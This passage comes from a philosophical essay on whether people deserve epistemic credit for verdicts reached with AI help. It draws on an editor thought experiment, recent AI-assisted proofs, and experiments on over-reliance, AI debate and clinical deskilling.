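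The comparison with friends is also limited, because a friend known to be honest may well say when they are unsure, and may be ashamed of having misled you. An assistant's good record with repeated measurements gives the editor no such assurance about an unfamiliar kind of trial. Smart and Clowes can reply that trust should always be for a particular purpose, but the editor then has to recognise when a manuscript falls outside that purpose.

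### Credit by two routes

If the argument is sound, nobody can make an assistant part of their mind and use it responsibly at the same time. This would rule out credit only if credit required both, and neither reliabilists nor responsibilists say that it does. Reliabilists don't require reflection, and people can take the care that responsibilists look for when using a tool as well as when examining their own thoughts. So a person could earn credit for a reliable ability that includes the assistant, without reflecting on it, or for the care they take in using the assistant as an external tool.

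The editor in Habitual can take only the first route. Accepting answers without deliberation does not forfeit credit, but it earns credit only if the editor has learned to notice the assistant's mistakes. Even then, the credit is for accepting good verdicts and rejecting some bad ones. The editor would get credit for finding the flaw in the manuscript only if the assistant were also part of their mind, and ease of use is not enough to make it so.

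The editor in Tested takes the second route and deserves some credit for choosing a good source. Trusting that source automatically from then on, as Smart and Clowes suggest, saves time but adds nothing to that credit.

The editor in Checked also reflects without extending their mind, and gets full credit because the reflection is about the manuscript itself. This credit doesn't depend on how transparent the assistant is or how often it makes mistakes. But an editor who checked every verdict this way would need to know a lot of statistics and would save much less time.

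An editor can combine the two routes by relying on the assistant without reflection most of the time and having a statistician check some manuscripts chosen at random. Suppose an update makes the assistant wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the statistician checks 25 of the year's 500 manuscripts, she has about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake, however fluent the mistakes are. The editor would then deserve credit for arranging a way to detect that the assistant had become less reliable, but would still not have done the statistical work on the other 475 manuscripts.

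## Whether credit requires understanding why the verdict is right

The editor in Tested may have excellent grounds for trusting the assistant and still be unable to say what is wrong with the manuscript. Some philosophers would see this as the important difference between Tested and Checked. They argue that people can get knowledge from one another but have to understand things for themselves, so understanding is the achievement that is really a person's own.

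### The house fire

Pritchard developed this proposal in *The Nature and Value of Knowledge* (2010), written with Alan Millar and Adrian Haddock. He had concluded from cases like Morris's that people can know things without achieving much, and from Henry's barn that they can achieve a true belief without knowing. He argues that understanding, unlike knowledge, always goes together with achievement.

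Suppose someone comes home to find their house in flames, asks a fire officer why, and hears that faulty wiring caused the fire. The homeowner has a rough idea of how bad wiring starts a fire, and so now understands why the house burned down. A small child who hears the same thing from the homeowner may know that the wiring caused the fire, and can tell friends about it, but doesn't understand why the house burned down because the child has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

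Pritchard then considers two cases involving luck. In the first, a case of intervening luck, the homeowner asks someone in a fire officer costume, who makes up an answer that happens to be right. The homeowner neither knows nor understands why the house burned down. In the second, a case of environmental luck, the homeowner happens to ask the only real fire officer in a group of partygoers dressed as fire officers. Pritchard thinks the homeowner doesn't know the cause, since anyone else there would have given a false answer, but does understand why the house burned down. If so, understanding is compatible with environmental luck but not with intervening luck, and the same is true of an archer's achievement.

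The verdict about the partygoers is controversial. Stephen Grimm holds that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and anyone who agrees will probably say that the homeowner has both knowledge and understanding or neither. The child's case is better evidence for Pritchard, because almost everyone would accept that the child lacks something the homeowner has.

Even so, the homeowner took the officer's word that the wiring was faulty, and can claim as their own only the understanding of how faulty wiring leads to a fire. An editor can claim more, because they can check in the manuscript that each patient gave ten readings. If they also follow the statistical reasoning, they no longer depend on the assistant's word for anything. It also doesn't matter any more that the other nine assistants on the menu were bad at statistics, because this editor would have seen that their explanations were wrong.

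In *Neuromedia and the Epistemology of Education*, Pritchard (2018) connects understanding with activity. People can know things just by being told, but to understand a mathematical principle they must grasp why it is true and how its parts relate.

A pocket calculator shows the same difference. When it gives 408 for 17 times 24, you know the answer much as you would if a reliable friend had told you. You may also understand why it is right, if you can see that 17 times 24 is 17 times 20 plus 17 times 4, but the calculator didn't help you see that.

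### What someone who understands can do

Grasping is a vague idea. Alison Hills made it more precise in *Understanding Why* (2016) by listing what people can do if they understand why something is so. Applied to the manuscript, an editor who understands why the claim is unsound can usually:

- follow somebody else's explanation of why it is unsound
- explain this in their own words
- conclude that the claim is unsound from the facts that make it so
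- draw the right conclusion from similar facts in a similar case
- give the right explanation when told only that the claim is unsound
- give the right explanation in a similar case

The similar cases are there to exclude people who have learned an explanation by heart. The editor in Tested might repeat the assistant's remark that the 200 readings carry about as much information as 24 independent ones. If there are *n* patients, *m* readings from each, and a correlation of *ρ* between readings from the same patient, the equivalent number of independent readings is

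*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The denominator accounts for the fact that each reading partly repeats the information in the *m* − 1 others from the same patient. With 20 patients, ten readings each and a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 200/8.2, or about 24. Someone who understands this can see that taking twice as many readings from the same patients would raise it only to 400/16.2, or about 25, and that no number of extra readings would take it above 25, so the authors need more patients.

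An editor who understands the flaw would also recognise it in a dental trial that counts every tooth in a patient's mouth as independent. They would not raise the same objection to a trial that takes two readings from each patient and analyses only the change between them, because that leaves one number per patient. An editor who had merely learned to be suspicious of repeated measurements might wrongly reject that trial.

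Both editors may know that the claim in the manuscript is unsound, and the editor in Tested may even be more likely to be right about the next one. The difference becomes obvious when the authors reply that they took logarithms of all the readings and got the same result. The editor in Checked can answer at once that this doesn't help, because ten logarithms from one patient still resemble one another, while the editor in Tested has to ask the assistant again.

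Credit for a correct verdict doesn't seem to require understanding why it is right. Epistemologists often cite people who sort day-old chicks by sex very reliably but can't say what they are looking for. Their success is surely due to their own ability, though they couldn't do most of the things on Hills's list. The editor in Tested gets little credit for the verdict because it is due to the assistant's ability, not simply because the editor can't explain it. But few editors can spot bad statistics by instinct, so understanding is the most realistic way for them to develop that ability themselves.

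### Reliable answers without reasons

Some philosophers make understanding part of knowledge, or at least of the best kind of knowledge. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes internalist justification, which consists of reasons a person can reflect on, from externalist justification, which requires only a reliable source. On this account, language models offer their users externalist justification without the internalist kind. Hila worries that people will give up understanding in exchange for reliably correct results, and that societies will then produce less reflective knowledge.

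Hila sets three conditions on reflective knowledge. People must understand the basis on which a claim counts as true. Where they lack such a basis, they must consistently evaluate the reliability of their sources. They also have a duty to apply both standards within their domains of competence.

The editor in Tested does rather well by these conditions, since scoring the assistant on 200 cases is a clear example of evaluating a source. Whether that is enough depends largely on the editor's job. A cardiologist who edits the journal part-time has perhaps done all that could be expected. An editor who is the journal's statistician would fall short by doing the same, because the soundness of a statistical test is within their own domain and they ought to understand it.

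Hila also says that language models reliably transmit information whose reflective basis someone has already established. That was a reasonable description of most answers in 2024, and it still fits the editor's manuscript, because statisticians worked out the problem of repeated measurements long ago. It doesn't fit the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026, which includes proofs that nobody had found before. Those proofs contain the reasons in full, but people haven't yet understood them.

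### Nobody understands everything

If credit required complete understanding, hardly anyone would deserve it. John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work behind it. Mathematicians use theorems whose proofs they have never read. Even the editor in Checked probably learned the formula for correlated readings from a textbook and couldn't easily derive it.

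Someone who holds that credit requires understanding can reply that the editor only needs to understand why *this* claim is unsound. The editor must see that ten readings from one patient partly repeat one another, but does not need to understand the foundations of probability. Each of the 99 physicists can likewise earn credit for the part they understand without claiming credit for the rest.

Understanding also comes in degrees. One editor sees that the readings are related, another can work out how strongly, and a third can tell the authors which analysis to use instead. There is no obvious point on this scale at which the verdict becomes the editor's own, but that is a problem only if credit is all or nothing. If the third editor understands the flaw better than the first, we can give the third more credit, even though both reach the same verdict.

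### Learning from an AI tutor

A more serious objection to tying credit to unaided understanding is that an AI can also explain its verdict. The assistant said why the claim was unsound, and an editor who knows some statistics might follow the explanation and see that it was correct. Unlike the editor in Checked, this editor did not find the flaw unaided, but could still do everything on Hills's list. Is this editor's understanding any less their own than if a colleague had explained the flaw?

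In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first doubles the side, which makes the area four times as large, and then tries a side one and a half times as long, which is also wrong. Socrates draws the diagonal, and under questioning the boy sees that the square built on it has exactly twice the area. The boy would probably never have thought of the diagonal, but he is the one who sees that it works, and Socrates can't do this for him.

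It does not seem to matter to the boy's credit whether a person or a machine drew the diagonal, because he has done the same thing in both cases. A human teacher may deserve some credit for teaching well, and a machine perhaps can't, but this affects only who else gets credit.

There are better reasons to worry about whether people who learn from an AI come to understand the subject. A fluent explanation can make people think they have followed it when they haven't. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found in 2002 that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zips, lower after trying to explain how the devices worked. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers had to learn an unfamiliar code library. Those who used AI understood it less well than those who didn't. This is evidence that people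 may learn less from an AI, but not that what they do learn is any less their own.

Experienced researchers use AI as a tutor too. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) states that its authors found "conversations (for lack of a better word)" with ChatGPT about existing tools in geometry extremely helpful while they were developing their main ideas. They still describe those ideas as their own, which seems consistent. If they had talked to a helpful geometer instead, they might have thanked that person by name, but they would still have called the ideas their own.

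### The Yang–Mills proof

The theorem in that paper is about a two-dimensional model. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a much harder result, that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) recounts. Physicists have long used it to describe the forces between elementary particles, without a proof that the quantum version is mathematically well defined. OpenAI supplied the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

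Five outside experts reviewed the proof before its publication and accepted it in November. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on Yang–Mills theories, chaired the panel. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had helped write the official statement of the prize problem that the proof addresses. A computer had already checked the proof, which raises the question of what was left for the reviewers to do.

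In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean version were standard, and whether it matched the informal proof. A computer can confirm that a conclusion follows, but people have to decide whether it is the conclusion they wanted. Similarly, a flawless proof that an animal has four legs and a tail doesn't establish that it is a horse.

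In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. Their verdict therefore combined two of the ways an editor might rely on an assistant. They relied on Lean for the validity of the proof, as the editor in Tested relies on a source with a good record, but they judged for themselves whether it proved the right theorem, and their own knowledge of physics explains why they were right.

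Other mathematicians have found that such judgments are necessary. In October OpenAI had also released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on what a Lean check shows, says that AI-generated code needs some tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post says that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. The post adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. But anyone who concluded that the conjecture was proved because the code had passed would have gone beyond what the check supported.

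Accepting the Yang–Mills proof is also different from understanding it. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the committee planned to publish the Lean version first and that another 1,147 pages would have to wait. When the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material on 25 November, they marked each item as unassessed. They also said they would organise meetings, for recruited experts and eventually for the wider community, to help people understand the results. By late November, physicists could therefore know that the theory exists by relying on five experts and a computer, but most of them had yet to learn why it does.

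Douglas and colleagues found that the submission does not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Credit in the sense of attributability doesn't depend on acknowledgment. If earlier researchers supplied ideas that the proof needs, their abilities help explain its success whether or not OpenAI names them. But a missing citation deprives them of recognition and misleads readers about how much of the discovery was new.

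### Discovering, judging and understanding

A person can therefore deserve credit for discovering a proof, for judging it correct or for understanding it, and AI has made it much more common to do some of these without the others.

Fermat's Last Theorem is in some ways the opposite of the Yang–Mills case. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, with help from Richard Taylor, and specialists have understood the proof for decades. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents put a proof into Lean in eleven days. Anthropic says the humans sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics beyond a one-line statement of the theorem. The AI checked a proof that people had already discovered and understood. The humans who ran the project could take credit for stating the goal correctly, as the Yang–Mills committee did on a larger scale.

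In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the Lean version runs to about 17 million lines and came with only a short explanatory note. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the note credits Claude with one ingredient, the length of a chain in the argument. So Alpöge and Claude appear to share the discovery, Lean establishes that the proof is correct, and other mathematicians will get their understanding from explanations that people or AI systems write later, since no one will get it by reading the code.

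A short proof doesn't guarantee understanding either. The Jacobian conjecture says that if a map between points is defined by polynomials and a certain determinant of it is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses it. In July 2026 someone using Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample in three dimensions. A good student can check it by computing the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place, which makes it impossible to reverse. The student can then be certain that the conjecture is false. Yet Terence Tao, as Chuma and colleagues report, said that the construction looked like a "massive miracle", and wrote a "digestion" of it.

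This complicates the comparison between Tested and Checked. The student has checked everything personally, without trusting anyone, but still can't say why such a map should exist or how to find another. Checking gave the editor understanding only because the flaw in the manuscript was self-explanatory once seen.

Tao has also noticed that some people who get AI to solve a problem can't answer questions about the solution or give talks on it. Their position is close to that of the editor in New. They may deserve credit for choosing a good problem, and perhaps for persisting with it, but not for understanding the solution or for much of its discovery. Chuma and colleagues call results that no human has absorbed "rootless" and say they are hard to teach or extend. Two of these researchers work for a company whose memory technology the paper recommends as part of the remedy, but their account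 of the problem doesn't depend on the product.

Authors can make these differences clear. Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that the physicist Edward Witten has been crediting Claude Opus in recent papers. A general acknowledgement like this is honest but leaves readers to guess what the AI did. The two-dimensional Yang–Mills–Higgs paper includes a more informative statement, which says that the authors had their main ideas by February 2026 and lists seven lemmas and propositions that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol helped to prove in the final stages. It also says that the authors carefully reviewed each one. They can thus claim to have discovered the main argument and to have judged those seven proofs correct, without claiming to have found them.

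*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* states that its author used Claude for the literature search, drafting and checking, and that "the argument, the judgements, and any errors are mine." People can make themselves answerable for errors by declaring that they are, but they can't come to understand an argument by declaring it theirs.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026) think it matters a great deal whether anyone understands a correct proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, they compare OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing it. They think a computer that solves problems outside this process produces only "dead logical artifacts", and so many of them that nobody has time to find the good ones.

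They are right that human attention is scarce, but they undervalue correctness. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved that the chance of winning many copies of a certain kind of quantum game at once falls at least polynomially with the number of copies. One of OpenAI's proofs shows that it falls exponentially, which Yuen had always meant to try to prove. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumes the proof is correct because it apparently has a Lean version, and says he will need time to digest it. He can already see that it starts where his own paper left off and gets past the limits of his method with techniques from neighbouring fields. So he learned something before any social process took place, and he knew what he still had to understand.

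Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives a practical reason for wanting more than correct results. If mathematicians understood the new ideas behind all 372 problems that OpenAI said it had fully or partly solved, they could use those ideas to do many other things. This is Hills's test of similar cases on a much larger scale. Aaronson admits that this reason doesn't apply to anyone who is happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well.

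That would leave people with correct results and useful applications, but the understanding would not be theirs. An AI getting there first does not stop anyone from acquiring it. Only one person or team can be the first to prove a theorem, but Yuen can earn full credit for understanding a proof he didn't find, and so can every student who later works through it.

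## What experiments show about the human contribution to AI-aided verdicts

The descriptions of the editor's four cases specify what the editor contributed, but with real people we need experiments to find out. Many experiments compare how often people are right with and without an AI's help. We learn little about credit from this comparison, because an editor who accepted everything from an excellent assistant would also be right far more often than before. A more informative test is whether people who judge an AI's answers do better than they would by accepting all of them.

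### What a person adds to the AI's answers

For yes-or-no questions, three quantities are enough to work this out:

- *q* is the share of questions that the AI answers correctly.
- *r* is the share of its right answers that the person accepts.
- *w* is the share of its wrong answers that the person rejects.

If there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects the wrong one gives the right one. The person is therefore right on this share of the questions:

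*qr* + (1 − *q*)*w*.

Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would be right on a share *q*, so the person's gain over always accepting is

(1 − *q*)*w* − *q*(1 − *r*).

The first part counts the mistakes that the person corrects, and the second counts the right answers that the person spoils.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose the assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and the editor accepts 97 per cent of its right answers and rejects 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Over 1,000 manuscripts, the editor corrects 40 of the assistant's 100 mistakes and spoils 27 of its 900 right answers. The editor is therefore right 91.3 per cent of the time, 1.3 points better than if they had accepted everything. If the journal then buys an assistant that is right 99 per cent of the time and the editor behaves as before, they correct four of its ten mistakes and spoil about 30 of its 990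 right answers. They are now right 96.4 per cent of the time, 2.6 points worse than if they had accepted everything.

The editor judges advice as well as before, but their judgment now introduces more errors than it corrects. With these rates, the editor improves on the assistant only if the assistant is right less than 93 per cent of the time. In general, the threshold is *w*/(*w* + 1 − *r*). In practice, the rates would probably change too. People may become less watchful when mistakes are rare, as baggage inspectors do, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

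Together, *r* and *w* show whether someone can tell right advice from wrong. An editor who rejects 40 per cent of the wrong answers and 40 per cent of the right ones can't do this at all, however critical they seem. Greco had this ability in mind when he suggested that people who learn from testimony must be reliable listeners. If the gain is large, the person's judgment is an important part of why the verdicts are right.

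An editor's gain in accuracy over an AI assistant working alone is not enough to show whether a verdict is attributable to the editor. Suppose the assistant is right only 40 per cent of the time and the editor tosses a coin to decide whether to believe it. The editor will be right half the time, a gain of ten points that involves no ability. Now suppose an editor works out every manuscript unaided, as in Checked, and is right 95 per cent of the time. If the assistant is right 99 per cent of the time, the gain is minus four points, yet every correct verdict is fully the editor's own.

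### People with an AI and the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

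The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two of the experiments used the same design and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, four points worse than the AI alone. The accuracy of their verdicts with the AI came mostly from the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone, out of a possible 27. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, people's own ability explains a good deal of the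 joint success in classifying birds.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because most of the 106 experiments tested older kinds of AI that could only classify or predict. But generative AI has produced much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, analysed 420 papers and found that people did better with generative AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments probably tested models that are now outdated.

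Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation. Dividing the task this way would also make credit easier to assign. If the editor judged whether a trial had measured the right symptoms and the assistant judged the statistics, the editor could claim full credit for the clinical part of a correct verdict.

People who use an AI poorly can deserve more of the credit for what they get right. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors with access would have scored much higher by copying GPT-4's answers. Because they did only about as well as the other doctors, they presumably relied mostly on their own reasoning, and what they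 got right was largely to their credit.

### Accepting wrong answers

Researchers call accepting an AI's wrong answers over-reliance, and someone who does this has a low *w*. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) warns that under-reliance, which means rejecting the AI's right answers and shows up as a low *r*, can be just as harmful.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think at once that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first study, 121 people answered seven questions of this kind unaided, and another 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly made the chatbot give the right answer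 to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

People without the chatbot were right 45.8 per cent of the time. Those who could use it were right 71 per cent of the time when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent of the time when it was wrong. About half of its answers were wrong, so these people were right about 51 per cent of the time overall, hardly better than if they had accepted every answer. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 per cent on average compared with 65 per cent for people without the chatbot.

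In the second study, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. In the third, some earned a small payment for each right answer and learned immediately whether it was right. The table covers the questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot. The last column applies the formula *w*/(*w* + 1 − *r*) to Shaw and Nave's results.

| Condition | Right answers accepted (*r*) | Wrong answers rejected (*w*) | AI accuracy above which it is better to accept everything |
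|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 20.2% | 73% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 25.4% | 56% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 27.7% | 46% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 20.0% | 62% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 42.3% | 84% |

The thresholds are generous, because people who rejected a wrong answer could then type in another wrong one. Even so, an assistant that was right 95 per cent of the time would be above all of them, and people who judged its answers with these rates would make them worse. With a 30-second limit, people rejected right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, perhaps because some ran out of time.

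The chatbot's mistakes in the experiment were unusually hard to catch because they were the ones people tend to make by themselves. An assistant whose mistakes looked odd might do less damage. Even so, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to accept the wrong answers in the first study, and payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected them in the third. People therefore seem to differ in how well they catch an AI's mistakes, and to do better when they try, as one would expect of an ability for which they could deserve credit.

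A reliable listener should also know when to believe neither their own answer nor the AI's. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer. When they had access to AI advice, they almost stopped declining, although the advice was usually wrong. Without a reward for accuracy, people with access to the AI answered more questions than people without it but gave fewer correct answers, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. Rewards made them seek less advice and answer more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" much less often than people without the AI.

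Experts also follow wrong suggestions. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Margondai and colleagues summarise, radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80 per cent when the suggestions were right and between 20 and 45 per cent when they were wrong. More experienced radiologists did better, but they also often followed the wrong suggestions. This is a problem for the view that a person who *could* have reached the verdict alone deserves credit for it. The radiologists had the relevant ability, but many of them evidently didn't use it when they were given a suggestion.

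### Finding out which answers were wrong

An editor who has used an assistant for a year can integrate it into their cognitive character only if they have a way to discover its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much difference discovering them makes.

In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an AI, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's original answer. After each conversation, the students learned whether their final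 answer was right. On the fifth question, the AI persuaded 95 per cent of the students for whom it had been right four times, and 61 per cent of those for whom it had been wrong four times.

The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students never learned the right answers. On the fifth question, the AI that had been right four times in a row persuaded 90 per cent of them, and the AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 per cent.

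In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly chose which of 420 students would get feedback. The last question was now the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The results below are for the students who talked with the AI.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback: students persuaded | 67% | 21% |
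| No feedback: students persuaded | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance. With feedback, the students clearly learned whom to trust, but this made those with a good adviser more likely to give up a correct answer when the adviser misled them. Similarly, the editor in Tested has good reason to believe the assistant's next answer, and so is especially likely to believe it if it is wrong.

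The students had some ability to recognise bad answers when they felt confident. In the first two experiments, each student began with a question on which they were very confident, when the AI had no track record yet. When the AI disagreed with them on that question, it persuaded 84 per cent if it was right and 57 per cent if it was wrong. On the last question in the first experiment, about which they were least confident, it persuaded 76 per cent if it was right and 82 per cent if it was wrong. That six-point difference could be due to chance, so there is no sign that the students could distinguish good arguments from bad ones on the questions where they most needed help. The editor in New relies on the assistant for questions of this kind.

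Suspicion didn't always help. Without feedback, students in the second experiment whom the AI had always misled were more likely than the others to say, correctly, that it had been wrong, yet they followed its final advice just as often. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, therefore treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. A person deserves credit for catching a mistake only if their doubts affect what they end up believing.

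These experiments are a harsh test because the AI was meant to persuade people and was allowed to say false things, whereas an editor's assistant presumably isn't meant to mislead anyone. Five short conversations are also much less than a year of daily use. But without feedback the students showed no sign of improving between conversations, which suggests that more conversations of the same kind wouldn't have helped much.

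In the fourth experiment, people followed an AI's advice 83 per cent of the time and another person's 65 per cent. This is relevant to the comparison between the editor and Morris, who asks a stranger the way. If Morris was not careful enough to deserve credit, people who consult an AI may often be even less careful.

### Judging a debate between two AIs

Someone who can't assess an AI's verdict unaided may be able to judge between two AIs that argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than they have. The judge hears the best objections to each answer without having to think of them.

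Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief, for example that such aircraft never existed. They chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement, and then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Other participants instead questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which might be the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

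Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, got a similar result for claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, whether they started with mainstream or sceptical views. A single adviser was especially harmful when it argued against the existing views of people in the mainstream group, reducing their accuracy from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent.

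Judges of a debate plausibly deserve more credit for a correct answer than people who accept a verdict. A debate gives them reasons on both sides, and they have to decide which are better. If they choose correctly because they see why one argument fails, they are like the boy in the *Meno*, who saw for himself that Socrates' diagonal worked.

But it isn't clear that the judges understood very much. Guessing would have been right half the time, so 57.6 per cent is a modest result. It looks like a large improvement partly because so many participants started with a false belief. Carro and colleagues also had some people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. These participants were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The researchers take the similar scores as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions.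 The result is compatible with that, but it is weak evidence that the judges had gained understanding they could apply to similar cases.

Confidence was a better guide to accuracy. Of the people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, only 28 per cent were at least 85 per cent confident afterwards, but they were right three times out of four. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, whereas having people discuss the question with one another after the debate made no difference. Much of the credit for the improvement from voting belongs to the group and to whoever designed the voting rule, rather than to any one judge.

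When GPT-5.2 chose between the same kinds of statements without a debate, it was right about 85 per cent of the time. The human judges would have been right far more often if they had copied its answers. Debate can still be useful, because people need it most when they don't yet know whether they can trust the AI. But these judges would have had to accept less accuracy to reach a verdict that was more their own.

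### What happens to unaided skill

Relying on an AI over a longer period could also weaken the abilities people bring to it. The evidence that has attracted the most attention comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Late in 2021 the centres introduced an AI that was switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months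 after.

The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, but more of them were men, who have adenomas more often. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation or a wider trend could be responsible. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also advised caution about blaming AI alone.

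Margondai and colleagues report a further criticism, that the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had lost skill. This seems less damaging than it sounds, because the average did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is proportionally as large as the drop in the main result, but there were too few examinations to rule out chance. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is more reassuring because those matter most to patients.

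A newer study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across. Experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using the AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while using the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was almost the same as at the start once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the doctors.

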